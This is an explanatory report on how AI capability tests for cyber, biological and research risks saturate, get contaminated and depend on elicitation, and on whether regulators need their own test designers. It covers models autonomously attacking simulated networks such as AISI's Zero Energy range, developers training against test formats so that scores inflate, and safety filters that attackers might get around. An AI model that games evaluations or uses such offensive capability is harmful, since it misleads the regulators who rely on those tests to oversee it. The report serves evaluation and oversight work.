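# Keeping AI capability tests current: why fixed test suites expire and whether regulators need staff who can design new ones

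## What AI models are tested for, and who does the testing

A capability test, or evaluation, measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, rather than how it usually behaves. A model may refuse every request for help making a poison and still know how to make one, and a capability test measures that knowledge. The models tested are mostly large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text. These models can answer questions, write programs and, with suitable additional software, operate a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

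A frontier model's abilities emerge from training, without anyone specifying them in advance. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reported that developers do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do, and that they find out by testing. Governments test for a narrower purpose, to learn whether a model could help someone do serious damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fair picture of what such a body tests for, which includes skill at attacking computer systems, knowledge of chemistry and biology that could also help someone make weapons, and autonomy, meaning the ability to complete long tasks without help, such as doing AI research or copying itself onto other machines.

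A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A test suite is a collection of capability tests that an evaluator runs together to support one judgement, for instance that a model is safe to release.

### A question and a task

In the simplest capability tests, a model answers questions and is marked on its answers. DualChem, the subject of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, consists of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, made it with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, described a typical question about how to synthesise a protein, which is "dual-use" because the same process could yield a good material or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the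 questions correctly. The best scored about 67%.

A percentage like that means little without a human score to compare it with. AISI therefore gave its own chemistry and biology questions, more than 280 in each set, to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models outscored the biology experts at the beginning of 2024 and were far ahead of them by 2025.

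DualChem recorded models' behaviour as well as their capability. Models that recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases, although Sehwag's team had expected them to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer could change this behaviour without removing any knowledge from the model.

An agent task instead gives the model a goal, a starting point and some tools, and the model has to act. AISI's hardest example in late 2026 is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks) that imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts at one machine with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its instructions give only the objective, which is administrative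 control over the research part of the network. The model then issues commands, reads the output, forms and tests guesses, and builds or repairs its own tools as it goes.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 per solution. Both reached the goal in every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never reached it.

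Scoring an agent task is harder than it looks, because the end state shows only part of what happened. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of booking a flight: checking that the booking exists will miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way. On Zero Energy, an AISI range, what the models did along the way was perhaps more important than the end state. AISI's staff saw them carry out original, experimental security research, which no model had done on an earlier AISI range.

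### What a score depends on

The same model can get quite different scores depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test (AISI calls it a "scaffold"). On SWE-bench, an open benchmark of software-engineering tasks, AISI found that in late 2024 the best harness raised the average success rate almost 40% above that of the strongest model with a minimal harness.

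A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. AISI concedes that it may generally underestimate what models can do. According to *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a report by the Swiss radio station RFJ, AISI called the Zero Energy results a floor, even though it had tested the models with their safeguards off. A better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved the results. Tests can also overestimate ability. A misconfigured Zero Energy router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the test somewhat easier than its designers intended.

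Contamination also distorts scores. It occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks, or close copies, so that the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. The usual defence is held-out tasks, which the test's owner keeps secret from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. When Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 original mathematics problems, it published only a handful of examples, which do not count towards the score. Scale held back the DualChem data for the same reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a testing programme in July 2026 that relies on "sequestered" data, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

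The tasks in a held-out test need to stay secret. Each new organisation that holds the tasks could leak them, so the owner of a good test has a reason to lend it sparingly.

### Thresholds, and tests that rule a danger out

Test results matter most where someone has promised to act on them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Pillay reported that by 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily committed to halting a release or taking other measures if evaluations revealed particularly worrying harms.

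Testers can seldom measure the danger directly, because nobody will let a model attack a real hospital's network. Instead, they use a rule-out test, which is easier than the real danger, so a model's failure is evidence that it has not reached the threshold. The Zero Energy range suits this purpose because it ran automated protection software but had no security team to watch for intrusions or respond to them. A model that cannot take over this network will presumably also fail against an equally well-built one that people are defending, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were reassuring on that point.

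Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Astra models' success does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Their success does remove the reassurance that came from models failing the test. That reassurance was already limited. Haigh also pointed out that many real companies may have weaker security than the simulated one, so a model that failed on Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could still get into them. A failure also doesn't rule out a capability if the testers did a poor job of eliciting it.

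### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Developers do the most testing, if only because they have the models first, and nearly all the major ones check their systems for harmful outputs and weak safeguards before release. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the company Scale AI, also test frontier models, often under contract to the developers. According to a California legislator in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, these contracts make some evaluators careful about what they say.

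Britain's AISI, a directorate of the government's science department, tests models before their release but relies on developers' goodwill for access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of NIST and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026; a presidential order now directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models and has had the power to investigate them since 2 August 2026.

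Of these public bodies, only the AI Office is a regulator in the strict sense, because AISI and CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything. But all of them must decide where to get their evidence about a model.

### Four ways for a regulator to get its evidence

A regulator can read test results that others have produced, and the AI Office began this way. On 29 August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects of those requests. If the answers fall short, the Office may evaluate the model itself. The Office is also exploring embedded evaluation, a much closer kind of review in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European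 Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on it in January 2027. Reviewing others' results requires staff who can spot a weak test harness or an inadequate computing budget in a report. It also requires that reports remain available, which isn't guaranteed. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

A regulator can run tests that others wrote, which gives it control over elicitation. Its staff choose the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and they can read everything the model did. But they rely on the author's idea of which danger matters and the author's guess at how hard the tasks needed to be.

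A government body can commission tests, choosing the subject and leaving specialists to build them. DualChem was developed this way under a cooperative research agreement: the government chose chemistry, and Scale provided the expertise in building evaluations. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, but this first benchmark appeared only after the centre's change of name in autumn 2026, more than a year and a half later. The EU is relying more heavily on the same method. IT Pro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has engaged two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory to develop cyber evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand. The hope is that private firms working with the laboratory will create and update test protocols faster than state bodies could alone.

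Or it can design tests itself, which in the full sense means having standing test-design capacity: permanent staff, money and facilities for writing, checking and replacing tests. AISI is the clearest case. In April 2026 it was testing models on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended simulated network, and it has since built a series of harder ranges, up to Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped with the building, and the NCSC helped review the network's security. Marius Hobbhahn, director of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Pillay that developing an evaluation costs far more than running one.

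One organisation can do several of these things at once, and a sensible one probably will. The dispute is over whether a regulator needs to be able to design tests.

### The claim in two forms

The strong version of the claim is that a regulator that can only run others' tests will always assess outdated risks. A weaker version is that this will often happen unless the regulator can get new tests quickly.

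Both forms rest on the same reasoning. The people who write a test have a particular danger in mind and set its difficulty for the models of the day. The transfer delay is the time between the authors' first use of the test and a regulator's. Models improve in the meantime. The test may saturate, meaning that the strongest models' scores cluster near the maximum and it no longer separates them, or the models may gain an ability that its authors never thought to measure.

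The strong form requires the delay to outlast the test's useful life every time, so one case in which an author hands a regulator a fresh and hard enough test would refute it. The weak form compares two durations, and people can measure both.

AI tests become outdated faster than they used to. According to Pillay, AI systems took five years to surpass humans on the 2010 ImageNet image-recognition challenge, and one year to solve GLUE, a 2018 language benchmark. When FrontierMath was released in November 2024, the best models scored 2%. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2%.

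Zero Energy is evidence both for and against regulators designing their own tests. AISI wrote it, so there was no delay in getting it from another organisation. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but RFJ reports that models solved it the first time it was used. A sceptic can fairly say that in-house designers were late too. However, AISI learned immediately that models could solve the range and could watch them doing something new, while a regulator waiting to borrow it would still have been waiting.

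Hjalmar Wijk of METR told Pillay that by the time a test saturates, "we need to have harder evals in place". He did not say who should write them, and a regulator could in principle meet this need through a reliable outside supplier.

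## How to tell that a test has stopped measuring

Wijk's advice to have harder tests ready by the time the current ones saturate works only if someone can predict when that will happen. Saturation is obvious at a score of 100%, but most tests stop being useful before then, and a few do so while the best scores still look modest.

Simon Ott and colleagues described these plateaus in *Nature Communications* in 2022 but gave no numerical rule for recognising one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and applied it to 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the strongest models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are that close but well below that maximum, they call it stagnated.

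The difference matters to whoever has to decide what to do next. A saturated test needs a harder successor. A stagnated one may have too few questions or unreliable marking, or all the current models may share a weakness that a later model will overcome. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where a later advance broke the plateau. (ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule.)

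The definition does not depend on human performance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models reached 93% in 2025 against 81.2% for human experts, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Outscoring the experts did not by itself make GPQA useless, because a test can still rank models that all score higher than people.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn closeness into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the five best scores on a benchmark and estimate how much each could vary by chance. For a score s on a test of n questions, the standard error is roughly

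SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

The "effective" number of questions, n_eff, is the square root of the real number, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. The error of the difference between the best model and the fifth-best combines the two:

SE(difference) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

They then divide the gap between the two models by that error, and convert the result into the index:

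R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(difference)

Index = exp(−R²)

When the gap is tiny compared with the error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap widens. The results are sorted into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. With 22 effective questions, the error of the difference is about 7.1 percentage points, so the two-point gap gives R = 0.28 and an index of 0.92, which is very high saturation. If all 500 questions count in full, the same scores give an error of 1.5 points, R = 1.33 and an index of 0.17, which is low.

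Akhtar and colleagues reported this sensitivity. When they counted every question in full, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. When they ignored test size, 23.3% did. The ranking of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in one case and 0.88 in the other. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated tests are, but poor for judging whether a particular test has passed a threshold.

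The square root was a practical choice, not a claim that 500 questions carry only as much information as 22. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and raw counts would have made the largest look unsaturated almost automatically.

The index can also be low when a test fails to separate two models. Under the paper's criterion, two models are statistically alike at 95% confidence if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. In the example, that threshold is 2.9 points even when all 500 questions count, so the two-point gap is too small to separate the models under either setting. Yet a gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives an index of only 0.02, and the index doesn't reach the "high" bin until the gap shrinks to about 0.6 standard errors.

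The formula also leaves out half of the definition. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish a solved test from a hard one on which the leading models score about the same. One example is FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 programming tasks from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, published scores on the day the test launched in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, led with 46%, and three other models tied at 42%. Putting the first and fourth scores into the formula gives 0.96, which would place a brand-new test in the "very high" bin even though more than half of its range is unused. Akhtar and colleagues would call that stagnation, but a reader who saw only the index could not tell that the test was unsolved.

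### What the 60 benchmarks showed

The team collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, added other widely cited ones, and kept text-only tests with good documentation and current leaderboards. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties such as each test's age, size, question format and who had written the questions. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. These categories shift considerably when one setting changes, so "about half" is a fair summary only for the setting used.

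Older benchmarks were more often saturated. The share rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age was one of the two most consistent factors only in a regression that considered all the properties together, and that result needs some caution because there were many properties and only 60 benchmarks. Perhaps more strikingly, over 40% of the young benchmarks were already saturated.

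Size was the other consistent factor, and tests with more questions were less saturated. Some of this effect is built into the measure, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even after the square root. Using more questions is still good advice, because a bigger test can detect smaller differences.

Several popular remedies made no detectable difference. Tests with free-form answers were no more durable than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but not after the team adjusted for age. They were 32.9 months old on average, against 48.9 for English-only tests. Popularity, measured by citations, also explained little after adjusting for age.

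The most surprising of these findings is that public and private tests had similar levels of saturation. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets among the safeguards that do not work. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to distinguish a useless safeguard from a very good one. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private tests saturated. The study does support the weaker claim that private tests can saturate too.

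Benchmarks written by experts held up better at the same age. Akhtar and colleagues singled out two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI, as unsaturated after long exposure. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version. That version had resisted saturation for years, so a test's past resistance is weak evidence that it will last another year.

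### Why a question stops being informative

A total score hides the fact that the questions wear out at different times. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this in a simple model. Each question has a difficulty θ, and the strongest models have an ability c on the same scale. The question's power to separate those models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here φ is a curve that peaks when difficulty equals ability and falls on both sides, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the question has become to models or their developers. The validity of the test, B, is the sum of d over all the questions, weighted by importance. The random noise in a model's score is inversely proportional to B, so halving B doubles the noise.

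The shape of φ is an assumption, since this paper does not measure it for frontier models. However, it agrees with item response theory, the branch of educational testing that Esposito and Zhang draw on. In the simplest version of that theory, the information in a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person or model answers it correctly. A question that a model gets right half the time carries 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

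On a test of 100 questions, a strong model might have a 99% chance of answering 60 correctly, a 90% chance on 30, and an even chance on the last ten. The test still provides 5.8 units of information about the model's ability, as much as 23 questions of ideal difficulty would, even though an expected score of about 91% makes it look nearly exhausted. The ten hard questions provide over 40% of that information and the 60 easy ones about a tenth, so anyone renewing the test should probably remove the easy ones first.

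Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2, because seven frontier models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts at launch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on those 40 with 72%. A model that got all 30 easy questions right and 72% of the rest would score 84% on the full set, so dropping the easy ones adds 12 points of apparent room for improvement without any new questions.

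Questions can also be too hard to be informative. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of professional work introduced in November, has finance and legal tasks on which nearly every model scores zero. These tasks may become useful as models improve, but for now they can't show which of two models is better at finance or legal work, or whether either has made progress.

METR ran into the same difficulty when estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, solved some of the longest tasks in METR's set. METR's central estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The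 lower limit was still useful, but the upper limit was poorly constrained because too few tasks remained that the model reliably failed.

METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

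Hard new questions are expensive to write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty, since fewer and fewer experts can write a problem that stumps the best models and still has an answer others can check. Models are not yet making up for the shortage of experts. According to Newsroom America, one of METR's tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

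### What contamination adds

Contamination harms a test in two ways. It pushes scores up, and it makes the affected questions less able to separate models.

A model that would answer 60% of a test correctly without memorised answers scores 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. A better model that has memorised none scores its true 65%, so a regulator comparing the two would rank them in the wrong order. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the error isn't random. Esposito and Zhang model this error as a separate bias that remains however precise the test becomes.

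The z in their formula covers more than leaked answers. A question also loses power when developers train against the test's format, typical subjects or scoring rule, which they can do without seeing a real question. That would explain why even a secret test can lose power. Secrecy prevents memorisation, but a developer can still build thousands of practice problems in the same style. Akhtar and colleagues suggest something similar, though their data cannot establish the cause.

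Easy questions are more likely to leak, according to Esposito and Zhang, because hard ones come from specialists and circulate less widely. Contamination therefore mostly affects questions that already fail to distinguish between models, because the models have become able enough to answer them.

In one example, an outdated test had inflated scores only slightly. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge test AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed saturated questions and any that had been public, corrected faulty ones and wrote new ones. Models then scored about two points lower on average, with a median fall of 0.6. Because Artificial Analysis made several changes at once, nobody can attribute the fall to contamination alone. The company is nonetheless relying on secrecy, and for the first time 60% of its overall index comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers.

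Total scores seldom reveal which problem a test has. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, its harder replacement. The newer models scored higher, even though their test was harder. They may have been more capable, the new test may have been nearing saturation, or its questions may have leaked, and the total scores fit all three explanations. The paper proposes publishing every model's answer to every question, and its authors have gathered more than 10.7 million such responses in a public archive, OpenEval.

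Esposito and Zhang disagree with part of this. They would publish how a test is built and run but keep the questions still in use protected, because releasing them makes the test expire sooner. The two positions are easier to reconcile for a regulator than for the public, since a test's owner can give the regulator each model's result on each question without sharing the questions' wording. A regulator that borrows a test should ask for at least these results, because it can't do most of the checks that would show the test has expired with only a total score.

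Evaluators keep using some tests after they stop being informative. RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily a model produces offensive text, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, but evaluators still used it widely after 2024. It measures behaviour more than capability, but the same habit keeps outdated capability tests in use.

### How long tests have lasted

Earlier tests also became outdated quickly. Esposito and Zhang recall that SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, lasted eighteen months before models passed the human score. Models started with much lower scores on recent tests, but most of those tests have not lasted longer.

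*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) is the source of the scores below for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, and for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The ARC-AGI-3 results come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026). The results for Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

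| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Interval | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | about 75%, December 2024 | about 85%, October 2025 | 10 months | Artificial Analysis now lists it as a legacy test |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5%, January 2025 | about 25%, October 2025 | 9 months | Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | Epoch AI declared it saturated |
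| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | under 6 months | Still in use |

Epoch corrected the Tier 4 problems in June 2026, so the early and late scores in that row come from slightly different problem sets. The 62.7% for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that included context-management features from OpenAI. The higher score would mean that ARC-AGI-3 was used up in six months, while the lower one leaves more than a third of its range.

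SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding test, would be misleading in such a table because its scores no longer measured coding ability accurately. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. A regulator watching only for scores near 100% would have missed these flaws, since the faulty problems held the scores down.

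Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said that his company's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater sells AI-driven attack testing and has reason to stress how good it is, but the article also quotes a similar complaint from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

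Tests that expire quickly also make trends harder to see. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up since 2024, but was limited mainly by how few benchmarks covered a long enough run of model releases. A test that lasts a year can rank that year's models but gives little evidence of how they compare with models from three years earlier.

### Tests with room left

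Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score a test can register. Several tests had plenty of headroom in autumn 2026. Every test in the table below except GDPx belongs to version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index.

| Test | What models have to do | Best score, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Specialist work in 11 fields, from chip design to law | 12% |
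| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work, counted only if everything passes | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows on a command line | 63% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 68% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics questions | 72% |

A low best score doesn't always mean that a test has room to measure improvement. Kan and colleagues caution that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment by sometimes blocking the models from working on the tasks. Part of the gap below 100% therefore reflects refusals, which a determined attacker might get around. These fields interest regulators most, and a low score caused by filters would falsely reassure them.

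An average score can also hide that part of a test no longer distinguishes between models. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond by 68% to 64%, but both scored 78% on the reasoning half. The difference came from the knowledge half, where they scored 58% and 50%. Comparing their reasoning would require another test.

The room left for higher scores can also shrink quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58 when version 5 appeared on 27 October. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

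Headroom is better expressed in months than in points. On ARC-AGI-3 the best score rose by more than ten points a month between March and September. At that rate, a test that starts near zero reaches its ceiling in under ten months. A team that needs five months to build a replacement, as AISI did for Zero Energy, would have to begin before the best score reached 50%. Scores rarely climb in a straight line, and a plateau may give the team more time, but it's safer to plan from the fastest recent rise.

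### Signs that a test is due for retirement

The owner of a test, or a regulator who relies on it, can check for the following signs whenever a strong new model appears. The numerical limits are rules of thumb, except the two-error limit, which is Akhtar and colleagues' criterion. One sign is a reason to examine the test more closely, and several together are a reason to replace it.

- The best model and the fifth-best are less than about two standard errors apart, counting every question. Run the test again before concluding anything, since a small test can produce this by chance.
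- The best score is within a few points of the highest that a perfect model could get. That limit may be well below 100% if some answer keys are wrong.
- Every strong model solves more than a third of the tasks on every attempt. Remove those tasks from the score and see how many remain.
- The upper end of a model's estimated ability has become very wide or has no limit at all, as METR's did at 66 hours.
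- One section of the test has stopped separating models, even though the overall score still does.
- Models do clearly better on old or published questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Contamination is the likeliest cause, and a larger test won't cure it.
- Many of the failures turn out, on reading the transcripts, to be refusals, broken tasks or wrongly marked answers.
- At the fastest recent rate of improvement, the best model would reach the ceiling before a replacement could be ready.
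- The test exists to rule out a danger, and one model has passed it. It may still rank models perfectly well, but it can no longer do the job for which the regulator uses it.

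## What a saturated test can no longer rule out

A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task itself, so it reassures a regulator only when a model fails it. A pass is weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models might pass too.

Anthropic explains how it uses such tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests and safeguards published with the model in February. Passing a rule-out test doesn't mean that a model has crossed the threshold, but the test can no longer show that the model is below it. Rule-in tests are harder and require reliable success on worrying tasks. Even passing one of those isn't decisive, because the chief executive and a designated officer base the decision on all the evidence. Some tests serve both purposes. On a pair of long virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled out the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, a score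 over 80% counted towards it, and a score in between meant more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one and 90% on the other.

### Why reassurance goes first

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a regulator's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | harmless)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a fresh test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. If the model fails, the regulator's estimate falls to about 1.5%. If it passes, the estimate rises to about 54%, so a pass is a real warning.

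A year later, harmless models have improved and 90% of them pass. A pass now raises the estimate from 20% to 21%, too small a change to be useful. A failure lowers it only to 11%, because so few harmless models fail that a larger share of failures come from something going wrong in the test.

Failing an easier test is stronger evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because a dangerous model is less likely to fail it. But harmless models also start passing easier tests sooner, so the tests that rule out danger most reliably tend to become outdated soonest.

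### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests. The model solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. But on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 66% with one attempt per task. The next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 83%, so CyberGym could still distinguish between models. It gave little reassurance, though, because Anthropic's staff had already seen Opus 4.6 do things that these tests didn't capture and that they had expected only from later models.

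This triggered no automatic response because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had no formal threshold for cyber risk. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on an online forum, objects that this left the response to Anthropic's discretion just as the tests stopped giving a useful signal. Anthropic did add safeguards, including faster detection of misuse.

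The policy did have a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company used sets of research tasks to rule this out. The scores in the table are for three successive models and come from the Opus 4.6 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which followed in April.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reference mark, with the expert time it represents |
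|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged walker | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
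| Second suite of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

On the first task, Opus 4.6 fell short of even the 200× that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work, but it reached 427× with an experimental harness. A regulator who had run only the standard version would have recorded a reassuring failure that reflected the harness more than the model's ability.

None of the three models reached the threshold on the compiler task. If a model must be able to write this compiler to replace a researcher, that one failure is enough to show that none of them can. Anthropic did not rely on this argument. It judged that most of the tests were no longer useful and turned to its staff instead.

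Sixteen technical employees answered a survey on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either had an easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, so its final count of yes answers was zero out of 16.

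The five may well have misread the question, since some of them had also said that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks. But Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the other eleven, so the checking could only lower the count. The same group's estimates of their productivity gains from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, which shows how far individual impressions can differ.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of its employees because most of the tests were saturated. Anthropic itself called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". An outside evaluator can rerun a benchmark but can't easily check the impressions employees have formed by working with a model inside the company.

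### Biology trials and the bar they have to clear

Opus 4.6 had also largely saturated the automated tests for Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which in February concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic relied instead on experts probing the model and on uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model.

In one trial, PhD biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Anthropic had earlier said an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. In the Opus 4.6 card, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a written protocol in the laboratory. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Two months later, participants using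 Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but well above the new one.

Anthropic published the change before it published the April result, and its reason may be sound. Still, a regulator who learned only that Mythos Preview had not reached the bar would have missed something important. Such trials also do not distinguish well between successive models. Users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than users of Opus 4.6, possibly because they had four days instead of three. Each group had only about ten people.

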